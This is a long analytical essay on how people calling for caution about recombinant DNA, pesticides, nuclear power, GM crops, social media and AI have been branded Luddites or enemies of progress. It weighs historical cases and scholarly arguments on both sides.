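# How safety advocates have been called enemies of progress: recombinant DNA, nuclear power, GM crops, social media and AI

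## What it means to be called an enemy of progress

People who ask for caution about a new technology are often accused of opposing all technology. This happened to biologists who publicly raised concerns about gene splicing in the 1970s, to opponents of nuclear power stations and genetically modified crops, to parents who wanted to keep children off social media and, more recently, to researchers who think advanced AI could be dangerous. The usual labels are "Luddite", "anti-science" and, in the AI debate, "doomer".

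Writers on technology disagree about the charge that safety advocates are enemies of progress. Some think the advocates often deserve it, because past warnings have held back useful technologies that turned out to be safe. Others think people use it instead of making an argument. Still others think name-calling changes little, and that accidents, costs and laws determine what happens. To choose between these views, we need to know what the charge means, starting with its oldest name.

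### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, with some last disturbances in 1817. They signed their threats with the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. *Luddites and Luddism* (Binfield, 2004) describes them as skilled artisans whose employers were using machines, run by lower-paid and less skilled workers, to cut wages and make inferior goods. War had closed export markets and bread was expensive, so a wage cut could mean hunger.

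In Nottinghamshire, where the frame-breaking began, the stocking knitters had worked on frames all their lives. They objected to hosiers using wide frames to make cheap fabric, which they cut and sewed into stockings instead of knitting each stocking whole. They also objected to hosiers hiring "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. The knitters thought the law was on their side. Binfield shows that they appealed to a royal charter of 1663, which gave their trade company powers to inspect work and prosecute people who sold substandard goods. As late as 1808, the company won a case in the court of King's Bench against a man who had set up shop without being a member.

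A February 1812 letter from Nottingham magistrates, reproduced in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, supports this picture. The magistrates thought the main motive was resentment of hosiers who paid "the under-price", and said the frame-breakers seldom touched other property. Someone who had carried off some cloth at Clifton sent it back the next day. However, a reward poster in the same collection concerns five frames at Lenton that masked men smashed even though the men who worked them said they were paid the full price. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, did want to get rid of the new shearing frames, which did their job. Yorkshire Luddites also murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. So "opposed to machines" is wrong about the Nottingham knitters but roughly right about the croppers, who opposed particular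 machines in their own trade.

Parliament answered frame-breaking with a bill to make it a capital crime. The poet Lord Byron spoke against the bill in the House of Lords (Hansard, *HL Deb 27 February 1812*). He said that one man at an improved frame did the work of many, and that the product was so poor the trade called it "Spider work". The Lord Chancellor replied that the rioters acted on a "mistaken notion", since all these improvements were to their advantage. A month later, a Manchester handbill signed "An Old Weaver" made the Lord Chancellor's case at greater length, comparing the rioters to ferrymen who riot against a new bridge. These were economic arguments that could be right or wrong, and they look bad in hindsight for handloom weavers. Britain had 250,000 of them around 1800 and 7,000 sixty years later, according to *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*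 (DJangi, 2025).

### How the name became an insult

The use of "Luddite" as an insult appears to be largely a product of the twentieth century. According to BBC News' *Are you a Luddite?*, the Oxford English Dictionary traces the word to 1811, but the general sense, a person who refuses new technology, only to 1970. Motherboard found, using Google's counts, that use of the word in books climbs from the 1960s. Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a history of the Luddite rebellion, told DjAngi that the state set out to make the Luddites look foolish, and that the meaning stuck because they lost. That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit the dates well.

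A well-known use, slightly older than the dictionary's example, comes from a 1959 lecture in Cambridge by C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a scientist, on the gulf between scientific and literary people. The best-known line of the part printed as *Intellectuals as natural Luddites* (2012 edition) is "Intellectuals, in particular literary intellectuals, are natural Luddites." Snow complained that such people had never tried to understand the industrial revolution, much less accept it. He was describing an attitude. The intellectuals had not broken any machines, as the historical Luddites had, and Snow was not answering a request to limit any particular machine. In a 1984 essay that Schultz (1996) reposted to a mailing list, the novelist Thomas Pynchon remarked that people like Snow had found a way to call their opponents reactionary and anti-capitalist at once.

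By then the word was turning up in disputes over safety. *Luddites Past and Present* (Donnelly, 1986) collected examples. In 1983 the American magazine *Discover* gave the name "the new Luddites" to opponents of genetic engineering who fought it with lawsuits. Others applied it to lawyers acting for opponents of nuclear plants. Donnelly, a labour historian, concluded that "Luddite" had become a "non-specific term of opprobrium", and Binfield calls its use as an epithet simply erroneous. Mark Forsyth, who writes about the history of words, told BBC News that historians complain in vain, since language will go on changing. Forsyth is surely right about usage. When the investor and White House adviser David Friedberg dismissed fear of AI job losses as "a Luddite idea" (quoted in NPR's *Get with the times*, 2026), people understood the word in its modern sense. Some young people now adopt the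 name with pride.

### What counts as an anti-progress label

An anti-progress label is a public claim that someone who asks for caution about one technology opposes technical progress in general. A person who wants a reactor to have a second cooling system may be wrong about reactors, but the request is not evidence of their views on vaccines or computers. The label's usual targets are safety advocates, people who publicly ask for limits, tests or delay because a technology may do harm, whether or not they want it stopped.

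Under this definition, the claim can be true. A few people reject all industrial technology, and the label is accurate when one of them asks for limits on a new machine.

The label "enemy of progress" is easily confused with other things people say to safety advocates. Critics may say that the advocates' fear is unfounded, as the Lord Chancellor told the frame-breakers, which is a factual claim that evidence can settle. They may say that a proposed rule would cost too much. They may also say that the advocates want a technology banned, which is not an insult if it is true. Critics made all three claims, and also used the label, in the American dispute over pesticides in 1962 and 1963.

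In 1962 Rachel Carson, a marine biologist and best-selling nature writer, published *Silent Spring*, an attack on the mass spraying of DDT and similar insecticides. In its second chapter she wrote, "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used." She objected that potent poisons had been given to people largely ignorant of the harm the chemicals could do, that the public had been exposed to them without consent, and that hardly anyone had first studied their effects on soil, water and wildlife. Her tone was less measured than her position. She wanted to rename insecticides "biocides", and a hostile reader could find pages that seem to argue against all insecticides.

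The best-known reply came on 3 April 1963, in an hour-long CBS television programme about the book. Robert White-Stevens, a chemist at the manufacturer American Cyanamid who spoke for the industry, wore a white laboratory coat. He said that if man were to "faithfully follow" Carson's teachings, "we would return to the Dark Ages", and insects, diseases and vermin would inherit the earth. This wording is from the transcript of Retro Report's *Malaria and the Silent Spring*; many later quotations drop "faithfully".

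White-Stevens was making a forecast, and he did not explicitly say that Carson hated progress. But his forecast makes sense only if she taught that people should give up chemical control altogether, which her book rejects. He turned a request for restraint with one group of chemicals into a programme for undoing modern life, again treating an objection to one technology as an objection to all. A defender could say that he exaggerated the harm her proposals would do. It is not always easy to distinguish that kind of exaggeration from calling someone an enemy of progress, but the test is whether the speaker is describing the consequences of something the other side proposed.

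In the same broadcast White-Stevens called the book's main claims "gross distortions of the actual facts" and said that neither experiment nor experience supported them, as Environment & Society Portal's *Silent Spring on Television* records. This is harsh, but it is a claim that evidence can test, unlike his remark about "the Dark Ages". His assertion that robins, whose disappearance Carson mourned, had increased by nearly 1200 per cent in two decades could also be tested. It rested on an annual bird count, and scientists quickly refuted it when the argument reached a scientific journal in 1964, according to Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back*.

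The chemical company Monsanto published "The Desolate Year", a parody of Carson's opening chapter that imagined a country starving without pesticides. Losing crops to insects is a real harm and fair to raise, but Monsanto, too, was arguing against a total ban, which Carson had not asked for.

In 1963 the President's Science Advisory Committee wrote that "elimination of the use of persistent toxic pesticides should be the goal", as quoted in a later National Academy of Sciences report. A newspaper could have accurately reported that the committee wanted to end the use of these pesticides without labelling anyone an enemy of progress.

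Environment & Society Portal's *The Personal Attacks on Rachel Carson as a Woman Scientist* recounts that Ezra Taft Benson, a former agriculture secretary, wrote privately that Carson was "probably a communist". That insult was not about technology. Carson listed "bird lover" and "priestess of nature" among the insults she received, and took them as an attempt to weaken a cause by discrediting its champion.

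### Frames, precaution and false alarms

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes one question about it central. White-Stevens's frame was progress, with a choice between going forward with chemicals and going back to the Dark Ages. Interior Secretary Stewart Udall used a different frame in testimony to Congress that May. He said the basic question was how people could use chemicals without harm, not whether chemicals were needed (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *Secretary Udall Testifies*, 1963). A third possible frame is accountability, which asks who allowed the spraying and who answers for the damage. None of these frames is a lie, but each leads the listener to look for different facts.

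Precaution means acting to limit a possible harm before anyone has proved it. Carson gave the usual reason in *Rachel Carson's Statement before Congress 1963*, that by the time the side effects of a technology are apparent, it is often too late to reverse them. The precautionary principle turns this into a rule for governments. In the version that most states accepted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the technology. Critics answer that delay also does harm, which a rule that counts only the dangers of going ahead will miss.

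People who call safety advocates enemies of progress like to cite false alarms, warnings that led to limits on something later shown to be safe. Since about 2000, American conservatives and libertarians have accused Rachel Carson of causing millions of malaria deaths by getting DDT banned, and a 2012 book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, refers to her "false crises". The deaths are real. But Burkina Faso never banned DDT against disease-carrying insects, and Retro Report found malaria rampant there because mosquitoes had become resistant to it, a problem Carson had warned about. Even if the ban had caused the deaths, they would not show that her warning was false. For that, her accusers would need to show that DDT was safe to spray the way Americans had sprayed it.

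A moratorium halts an activity for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Unlike a ban, it is designed to end, though opponents often suspect that it will become permanent, and supporters sometimes hope it will.

Finally, a durable measure is a rule that, ten years later, is still in force, still enforced and roughly as strict as it was at first. The definition includes enforcement because a law can lose its effect before it is repealed. Parliament outlawed the gig mill, a machine for raising the nap on cloth, under Edward VI in the sixteenth century and did not repeal the ban until 1809. By then Yorkshire manufacturers had been running gig mills for years.

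### Four disputes

- **Recombinant DNA, from 1974.** American molecular biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They wanted time to assess the hazards.
- **Nuclear power, from the 1960s.** Local protests grew into the mass movements that Bauer (1995), in *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power, information technology and biotechnology*, describes across Europe. Some opponents asked for stricter safety rules, others for a halt to new plants or an end to nuclear power.
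- **Genetically modified crops, from the 1980s.** The American activist Jeremy Rifkin went to court to stop outdoor tests of engineered organisms until the government had reviewed their effects on the environment. Later campaigners asked for labels on food, moratoria or bans.
- **Social media, from the 2010s.** Parents, psychologists and some public officials asked for minimum ages and for limits on features that keep children scrolling. Some also wanted health warnings and schools without phones.

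## The case that the charge is often deserved

The most serious defence of the charge is that people who try to remove the risks from new technologies often make life more dangerous. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument most fully in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. Wildavsky inspired the American policy analyst Adam Thierer's book on "permissionless innovation", the rule that people should be free to try a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of technology policy at Harvard, studied who resists inventions and why.

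Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Delaying a useful technology harms people, but nobody sees who they are.
2. Technologies become safe through use, so those who insist on safety beforehand get less of it.
3. People who object often have something to lose, or convictions that no evidence will shift.
4. It is therefore fair to warn the public that it is hearing a familiar kind of objection, one that has usually been wrong.

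The list combines the work of several people, and Mokyr's own account contradicts part of it.

### The victims of delay

When a new drug kills a patient, the family knows what to blame, but when a regulator takes three years to approve a drug that works, nobody counts the patients who die of their disease in the meantime as victims of the delay. Supporters of Golden Rice, a rice engineered to supply vitamin A, make this argument about children who went without the rice, and supporters of nuclear power make it about people who breathe coal smoke.

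Wildavsky added that a safety rule can kill through its cost, because richer people live longer. *Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, cites an estimate by Peter Huber, a writer on liability law, that for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 per cent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, attributes to Wildavsky the minimum test that a safety rule must save more people than it kills. The test is hard to object to, but Huber's comparison is less convincing, because well-paid workers differ from badly paid ones in more than their pay, and the cost of a rule to a factory does not simply come out of its workers' wages.

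People may also replace what they have given up with something worse. In *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of Wildavsky's book for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Walter Olson gives the example of needless precautions that raise air fares, so that more people drive between cities. He also argues that an expensive regulation can take more lives than it saves, "though we can never know how or whose". Later he mocks Americans for fearing pollution because its effects are invisible and unprovable. But nobody can identify the person whose cancer came from the water supply, either. Caution and haste can both have hidden victims, and the only way to compare them is to estimate how many each has.

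### Learning from mistakes

In April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky wrote a letter to *American Scientist* titled *Trial Without Error*. In it, he considered whether the accident had refuted his recent article, "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", and thought it had not. He wrote that first models are rarely reliable, that engineers improve them by finding out what goes wrong, and that the steam engine would never have survived a demand for guarantees in advance.

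Wildavsky thought opponents of nuclear power were making that demand. He called it "a Kangaroo Court declaring modern technology guilty as charged", and said it would stop every other new activity as well as nuclear power, which they intended to stop. He also said that the case for prohibition was "not a conclusion based on events but the premise". He was giving reasons for the anti-progress label, accusing his opponents of using a standard that no technology could meet and of choosing it because it gave the answer they already wanted.

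He distinguished anticipation, which means predicting harm and preventing it, from resilience, which means coping with harm after it appears and learning from it. In the chapter *Anticipation versus resilience* he argued that anticipation is the better strategy only under strict conditions, which he listed as "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated". Since people seldom know all that about a new technology, he usually preferred resilience.

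These conditions concern what people know, and leave out how bad a mistake might be and whether anyone could undo it. Boiler explosions killed people in small numbers, and engineers could learn from each one. An error that kills a million people at once does far more harm before anyone can learn from it. Wildavsky partly accepted this. In the letter he was willing to guard against the most likely and most dangerous evils, and he said he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the energy industry. So a safety advocate who believes a technology is among the most dangerous is asking for something Wildavsky allowed, and they would have to argue about whether that belief is true.

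It is also doubtful that many people have demanded trial without error. Some have come close, such as the scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists who drew up the Wingspread Statement, one of the stronger versions of the precautionary principle, in 1998. But *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union Law* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) examined 15 pieces of legislation and court decisions and found a looser practice, in which legislators applied the principle inconsistently and judges tended to ask for plausible evidence of a hazard before allowing precaution. Many safety advocates also ask for tests, which are themselves trials, on a scale where errors do less damage.

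### Interests and convictions

Mokyr (1996), who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, wrote in *Innovation and Its Enemies* that technological progress has "many powerful enemies", people with a vested interest in the status quo or an aversion to any change. In one of his examples, three Parisian coppersmiths invented a better military helmet in the 1560s but could not make it until the king overruled the armourers, who had exclusive rights to defensive weapons. In another, from 1855, the Viennese cabinetmakers' guild sued Michael Thonet, who had found a new way of making bentwood furniture, for not being a registered cabinetmaker. The court dismissed the suit. Guilds had often made their rules for legitimate reasons, such as protecting a trade's reputation for quality, but Mokyr thought that over time many of them used the same rules against newcomers.

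Mokyr's explanation is that nearly every invention leaves somebody worse off. The losers cannot stop it by refusing to buy the product, because other people can still buy it, so they turn to parliaments, courts and regulators. Mokyr regarded this as rational and set out to show that economists can explain it without blaming technophobia. He thought that resistance might sometimes benefit society, and he noted that some objectors want a different new technology, which the market would have passed over. So despite its title, his paper gives little support to the idea that objectors dislike progress as such. The armourers, for example, wanted to protect their trade in helmets, and we have no reason to think they opposed unrelated inventions such as the printing press.

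Having an interest in a dispute also doesn't make someone wrong. Robert White-Stevens worked for a pesticide manufacturer when he attacked Rachel Carson, but his claims about robins still had to be checked against the bird counts.

Juma reused Mokyr's title for a 2016 book. *Historical Examples of Opposition to Technological Progress* reproduces its passage on tractors, which describes American producers and traders of draft animals who feared for their way of life. Their lobby, the Horse Association of America, put out leaflets praising the mule as "the only fool-proof tractor ever built". According to Juma, the producers and traders knew they could not block the tractor, so they advertised the virtues of the animals. They certainly had an interest to protect, and they spent heavily on it, distributing a million copies of their publications a year in the early 1920s. But the economic historians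 Olmstead and Rhode, cited in the same overview, concluded that the tractor spread slowly mainly because of the Great Depression.

The claim about fixed convictions comes from a theory that people choose what to fear in order to defend their way of life. According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky, egalitarians distrust technology because they see it as one of the means corporations use to keep society unequal, while individualists see risk as opportunity and are optimistic about technology. In surveys, people's knowledge of a technology's hazards did not determine whether they thought it safe, even among experts in risk assessment. If the theory is right, we should be suspicious of some safety advocates, and equally suspicious of enthusiasts, whose confidence also came before the evidence.

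Wildavsky and Wildavsky also complain that the precautionary principle is "a marvelous piece of rhetoric", because it puts the speaker on the side of the public's health and makes opponents look indifferent to it. Their complaint fairly describes some campaigns, and it helps explain why people feel entitled to call the campaigners enemies of progress. But calling them Luddites in return does not settle whether the technology is safe.

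### An invented example

Suppose a new technology would save 10,000 lives a year unless it has a hidden flaw, in which case it would save nobody and kill a million people. The probability of a flaw is *p*. A safety advocate asks for a two-year delay for testing, which would halve *p*.

If the technology is sound, waiting costs two years of benefits, or 20,000 lives. The chance that it is sound is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of the delay is (1 − *p*) × 20,000 lives. Halving the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people saves, on average, *p* × 500,000 lives. The delay is worth having if

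*p* × 500,000 > (1 − *p*) × 20,000,

which is true when *p* is greater than 1/26, or about 3.8 per cent.

Someone who puts *p* at 1 per cent should oppose the delay, since on average it would lead to 19,800 deaths and prevent 5,000. Someone who puts *p* at 10 per cent should support it, since it would lead to 18,000 deaths and prevent 50,000. These two people may be equally fond of technology and disagree only about *p*, and calling one of them an enemy of progress does not show which estimate is better.

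The threshold also depends on the other numbers. If two years of testing would cut *p* by only a tenth, the delay would be worthwhile only when *p* was above about 17 per cent, so critics are right to ask what researchers would learn during a proposed delay. But the calculation leaves out the lives that a repaired technology would go on to save, and counting them would lower the threshold a little.

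A defender of the label could reply that it does bear indirectly on *p*. Most listeners cannot judge the science themselves. If warnings of this kind have nearly always been wrong, listeners can reasonably discount the next one, and a reminder of that record is useful. This argument depends on how often the warnings have been wrong.

### How often the warnings were wrong

In 2013 the European Environment Agency published a study of this by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of works, including a later book by Wildavsky.

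They then compared each case with the current science, relying first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on reviews by national agencies, and on journal articles if neither existed. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. Four cases met both conditions.

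| Verdict of Hansen and Tickner | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, asbestos in schools, monosodium glutamate |
| Alarm, but no government action | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
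| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu, southern corn leaf blight |

Two of the four have little to do with holding back technology. In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and in 1971 officials had farmers plant more corn than the country needed because they expected a severe return of a crop disease. The other two are the warning labels on saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that appears not to matter in humans, and officials' long reluctance to approve irradiated food.

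Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their count does not support so strong a conclusion. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that their criteria turned highly uncertain risks into "real" ones. For example, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and claimed associations as known causes. Cox pointed out that such criteria could make even a non-existent risk count as real. Monosodium glutamate is a questionable entry in their count, since the American food regulator classes it as generally recognised as safe.

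Cox was answering an earlier version of the study. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had already set out the definition in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, so the researchers set the criteria before the agency adopted the work. But the agency's volume consists mostly of cases in which governments ignored early warnings, so it was hardly a neutral publisher. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

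The study's categories also leave out some harm that matters to people who make the charge. The scare about the MMR vaccine and autism does not count as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Cases with disputed evidence are included in the total of 88 but cannot count as false alarms. Among the cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either a real risk or a false alarm, one in eight was a false alarm.

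A bigger difficulty is that all 88 cases were accusations, so the study measures how often critics of regulation chose bad examples rather than how often warnings are wrong. To find out how often warnings are wrong, it is better to start with the warnings, as the sociologist Allan Mazur did. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* summarises his book, in which he took 31 public controversies over health risks between 1948 and 1971 from an earlier researcher's list. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. The valid ones had more often come from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a citizens' group. The amount of hype was unrelated to whether a warning was valid.

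Mazur's list is short and old, and it includes only warnings that became famous. A reviewer quoted by Mazur's publisher noted that there was no comparable study of ignored warnings that later proved true. Still, on this evidence, false alarms are common but not the rule. Even if they were, that might not be enough to justify the charge, because it could be right to heed a warning that was very probably wrong. In the invented example, the delay breaks even when the chance of disaster is one in 26.

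### What would justify the charge

Someone who calls a particular safety advocate an enemy of progress needs to show that no evidence would have changed the advocate's mind, and a general record of false alarms doesn't show that. Signs of such a closed mind would be that the advocate never said what result would satisfy them, or that they asked for tests and repeated the same objections after the tests came out well. If the advocate drops the objection once the evidence is in, the charge is false.

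The critic also needs to show that the objectors held the technology back and that people suffered for lack of it. The charge against the horse lobby fails this test because the Depression caused most of the delay.

Food irradiation is the most promising of the four accepted cases for showing that the charge is deserved. The American food regulator withdrew its approval for irradiated bacon in 1968 after studies found harm in animals, a decision Hansen and Tickner consider reasonable at the time. In 1981 the World Health Organization reviewed the research and found food irradiated at doses below 10 kilograys safe to eat. Opponents continued to campaign, and in 2002 the consumer group Public Citizen was still raising concerns about chemicals that form when fatty food is irradiated. Some opponents, however, worried that food companies would use irradiation to cover up dirty processing. Feeding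 irradiated wheat to rats could not have settled that concern, so their continued opposition was not necessarily a refusal to accept evidence.

The harm is just as hard to establish. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year, so irradiation probably had some benefit to offer. But the regulator began approving it for more foods in the 1980s, and many observers think the main obstacle since then has been that shoppers do not want to buy irradiated food. To blame the campaigners, a critic would have to show that they had put shoppers off, and that cleaner slaughterhouses would not have protected the people who fell ill just as well.

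## The case that the charge takes the place of argument

Some writers think people call safety advocates Luddites because it is much easier than showing that an advocate has a closed mind and that people suffered because of it. They also think the label mostly serves to keep reasonable critics away from decisions.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Look Out for the Luddite Label* (MIT Technology Review, 1997) that calling critics of technology Luddites takes the place of argument. He noticed that people often say "I'm no Luddite, but" before "even the most tepid criticism" of a technology. Newspapers were then reporting on a movement of "Neo-Luddites", a varied group of writers and activists, only some of whom had chosen the name. According to Winner, they did not oppose technology as such and had definite ideas about which technologies were good, preferring renewable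 energy to coal and oil, for example. One of them, the novelist Wendell Berry, wrote lovingly about traditional farm implements. Another, the filmmaker Godfrey Reggio, used the latest cinematography to show the dangers of industrial production.

Winner thought that calling such people anti-technology "effectively excludes them from policy debates". His example was a council that advised President Clinton on the "information infrastructure" and assembled a panel to consider putting computers in schools. Nearly all the panellists were known enthusiasts, and reports on the council's deliberations stressed that the panellists agreed. The council did not invite two prominent sceptics, Neil Postman of New York University and Larry Cuban of Stanford.

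This example doesn't fully support Winner's claim. He doesn't show that anyone involved had called Postman or Cuban a Luddite, and organisers who want a unanimous report have a reason to leave out sceptics whether or not anyone calls them Luddites. Some of the Neo-Luddites also fit the label better than Rachel Carson did, because they thought the whole technology-driven world was moving too fast in the wrong direction.

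### How a label could silence a critic

Winner says little about how people go from insulting someone to excluding them. Suppose, for example, a nurse complains that one wrong keystroke on a new drug pump can give a patient ten times the intended dose, and asks the manufacturer to add a confirmation screen.

If a nurse objects to a pump's keypad and a manager replies that nurses always resist new equipment, the discussion shifts from the keypad to whether the hospital should have modern pumps at all. In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006), the British sociologist Brian Wynne criticised a 2004 government plan for narrowing the choice in a similar way. He complained that it left the public only "indiscriminate acceptance, or refusal", with no room to negotiate conditions that might make an unacceptable technology acceptable. *Beyond the False Dichotomy*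 (Herbosch, 2026) makes a related complaint about AI regulation, that people often present innovation and safety as rivals.

Once the conversation is about nurses' attitudes, people start to ask whether nurses fear computers or want to protect their jobs. The hospital might offer them a training course without anybody looking at the keypad.

Other nurses who have had trouble with the pump now have a reason to keep their distance from their colleague. If they speak up, they begin by saying how much they like new technology, and may add that they don't agree with everything the colleague says. The disclaimer protects them, but it also reinforces the idea that some opponents are unreasonable and hints that the colleague is one of them.

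Later the hospital sets up a committee to choose its next pump, and the manager picks members for their constructive attitude. The committee truthfully reports that no member raised concerns about keypads.

The story is plausible, but it could go differently at any point. The manager might grumble about nurses and still have someone check the pump that afternoon. Winner has evidence that people make the disclaimers and that sceptics are sometimes not invited, but no evidence that the label is the reason.

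### Fear and pain

Martin Bauer, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, studied replies that treat an objection as a symptom. In *Technophobia* (1995), he found that the idea of a morbid fear of technology recurs from time to time. A nineteenth-century version, "siderodromophobia", covered fevers after railway journeys, railway workers' hysterical aversion to their work, and mental agitation at the mere sight of a passing locomotive. Some Americans later described opposition to nuclear power as "nuclear phobia".

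Researchers also measured "cyberphobia", an allegedly irrational anxiety about computers. They screened a population with a psychological test and counted anyone who scored above a chosen threshold as phobic. Bauer objected that this treats people who don't use computers as having something wrong with them. A high score might mean that someone is anxious without reason or that they have used a badly designed computer, and researchers cannot tell which from the test.

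Bauer also reviewed studies of companies that give another reason to doubt the diagnosis of technophobia. Researchers had traditionally found more resistance to new methods at lower levels of a firm. When computers arrived, they found resistance at the top and bottom, while middle managers led the change. Middle managers became likely to resist when later manufacturing methods threatened their own positions. If technophobia were a trait of certain people, it would be odd for resistance to shift according to whose job was at risk. This pattern fits Mokyr's account of resistance as self-interest at least as well as it fits Bauer's.

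For Bauer, resistance as the "enemy of progress" is "only a part of the story", and he preferred to think of it as acute pain. Someone who steps on a broken ankle feels pain, pays attention to the ankle, realises that walking on it is a bad idea and stops. Bauer thought that resistance similarly leads people developing a technology to look at what they are doing, notice that something is going wrong and change it. He therefore set aside why people resist and studied what happens when they do.

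Bauer had some evidence. For his doctoral research he followed a software project at a Swiss bank over eight years and traced how staff resistance affected it. He took the resistance as a sign that users and designers expected different things. In nuclear power, opponents pushed safety standards higher than the industry had envisaged, though this also made the power more expensive. Disputes over technology have also led governments to set up public hearings and new ways of assessing technologies in advance. Bauer found it paradoxical that people who resist innovations bring about new institutions.

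If Bauer is right, a company that defeats its critics by dismissing them as technophobes also loses information about its product, and may make any problems worse by carrying on.

### What the public doesn't know

Experts may also attribute opposition to ignorance. Social scientists call this the deficit model, the assumption that the public opposes a technology because it lacks knowledge. Wynne, one of the model's main critics, accepts that most people, including scientists, know little about most science, but he denies that the public's ignorance explains its opposition.

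He traces the first explicit versions to the 1970s, when experts began to separate the "real" risks of nuclear power from the risks the public perceived. They complained that people feared routine emissions from power stations, which were less dangerous than driving or cycling. But Wynne points out that these experts counted only deaths from routine emissions. People also worried about radioactive waste, uranium mining, nuclear weapons and civil liberties, and wanted to know how many more plants would follow the first. Explaining the risk from emissions would not have addressed these concerns, which Wynne says the institutions in charge dismissed as "unscientific" and "emotive".

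The argument came up again with genetically modified crops. People can misunderstand genetics and still have a good question about who profits from the research, but experts took the public's mistakes to mean that no well-informed person could object to the crops. Surveys in the 1990s, for example, found that more than 30 per cent of Europeans seemed to believe that only modified tomatoes contain genes.

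Wynne thinks that experts who publicly abandoned one version of the deficit model tended to take up another. He lists five versions, in which the public is ignorant of the facts, lacks trust, does not know the benefits, fails to see that scientists are not responsible for how others use their work, or wants a certainty that science cannot give. Robert May, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, complained of an "erroneous expectation that life can be 'risk-free'". Wynne says this complaint was largely without evidence. In studies that asked open questions, including some on GM crops, people usually took it for granted, according to Wynne, that nobody could predict every effect. They did not conclude that the technology should stop, but they wanted the institutions to admit their uncertainty and to have a plan for surprises, with somebody answerable for it. They also wanted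 a public debate about the interests and purposes behind the research.

This is Wynne's most useful evidence on the anti-progress label, because experts had described these people as fearful or anti-science, and they turned out to want conditions. He lists the idea that the public is "unambiguously pro- or anti-technology" among the myths that scientists believe about the public. But this kind of research is better at identifying people's reasons than at counting how many people hold them.

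Others have largely accepted the criticism. According to Boston Review's *The Inflated Promise of Science Education*, two decades of evidence count against the deficit model, because teaching people more science does not reliably make them more supportive. Bauer and colleagues (2007) agreed that Wynne and his allies had identified a real mistake in experts' common sense, but thought the critics had wrongly blamed survey research for it, as though measuring public knowledge meant believing that ignorance causes opposition.

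### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), the economist Albert Hirschman looked at reactions to the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state, and found the same three arguments against reform each time. He developed them in a 1991 book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction*.

The *perversity* argument is that a reform will have the opposite of its intended effect. A manager at the hospital might say that nurses will learn to click through the confirmation screen without reading it and will make more mistakes than before. The *futility* argument is that the reform will change nothing, because tired staff make errors on any machine. The *jeopardy* argument is that the reform would do too much harm because it endangers something already achieved, such as the nursing time the pumps have saved.

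People who call a safety advocate an enemy of progress are mostly making a jeopardy argument, in which progress is the thing in danger. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, quotes a version from Gustave Le Bon, a French writer on crowds. Le Bon thought it "fortunate for the progress of civilisation" that ordinary people gained power only after the invention of mechanical looms, steam power and railways, because they would have prevented these inventions or allowed them only after revolutions and massacres. Robert White-Stevens made the same kind of argument when he warned that Carson's teachings would bring back the Dark Ages. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), in its account of the rhetoric against AI rules, quotes another example from OpenAI, which warned of a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake America.

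Anyone making a proper jeopardy argument has to say what would be lost and how. The manager, for example, can measure how long the confirmation screen takes. Someone who simply calls the nurse a Luddite still implies that something will be lost, but offers no claim that can be checked.

The word "Luddite" also suggests that opposition is futile, because the Luddites famously lost. In a later essay for The American Prospect, Hirschman described a matching argument that reformers use, that their policy is the "tide" of history and that it is "futile as well as knavish to oppose" it. People who call their opponents Luddites are making the same argument about a technology.

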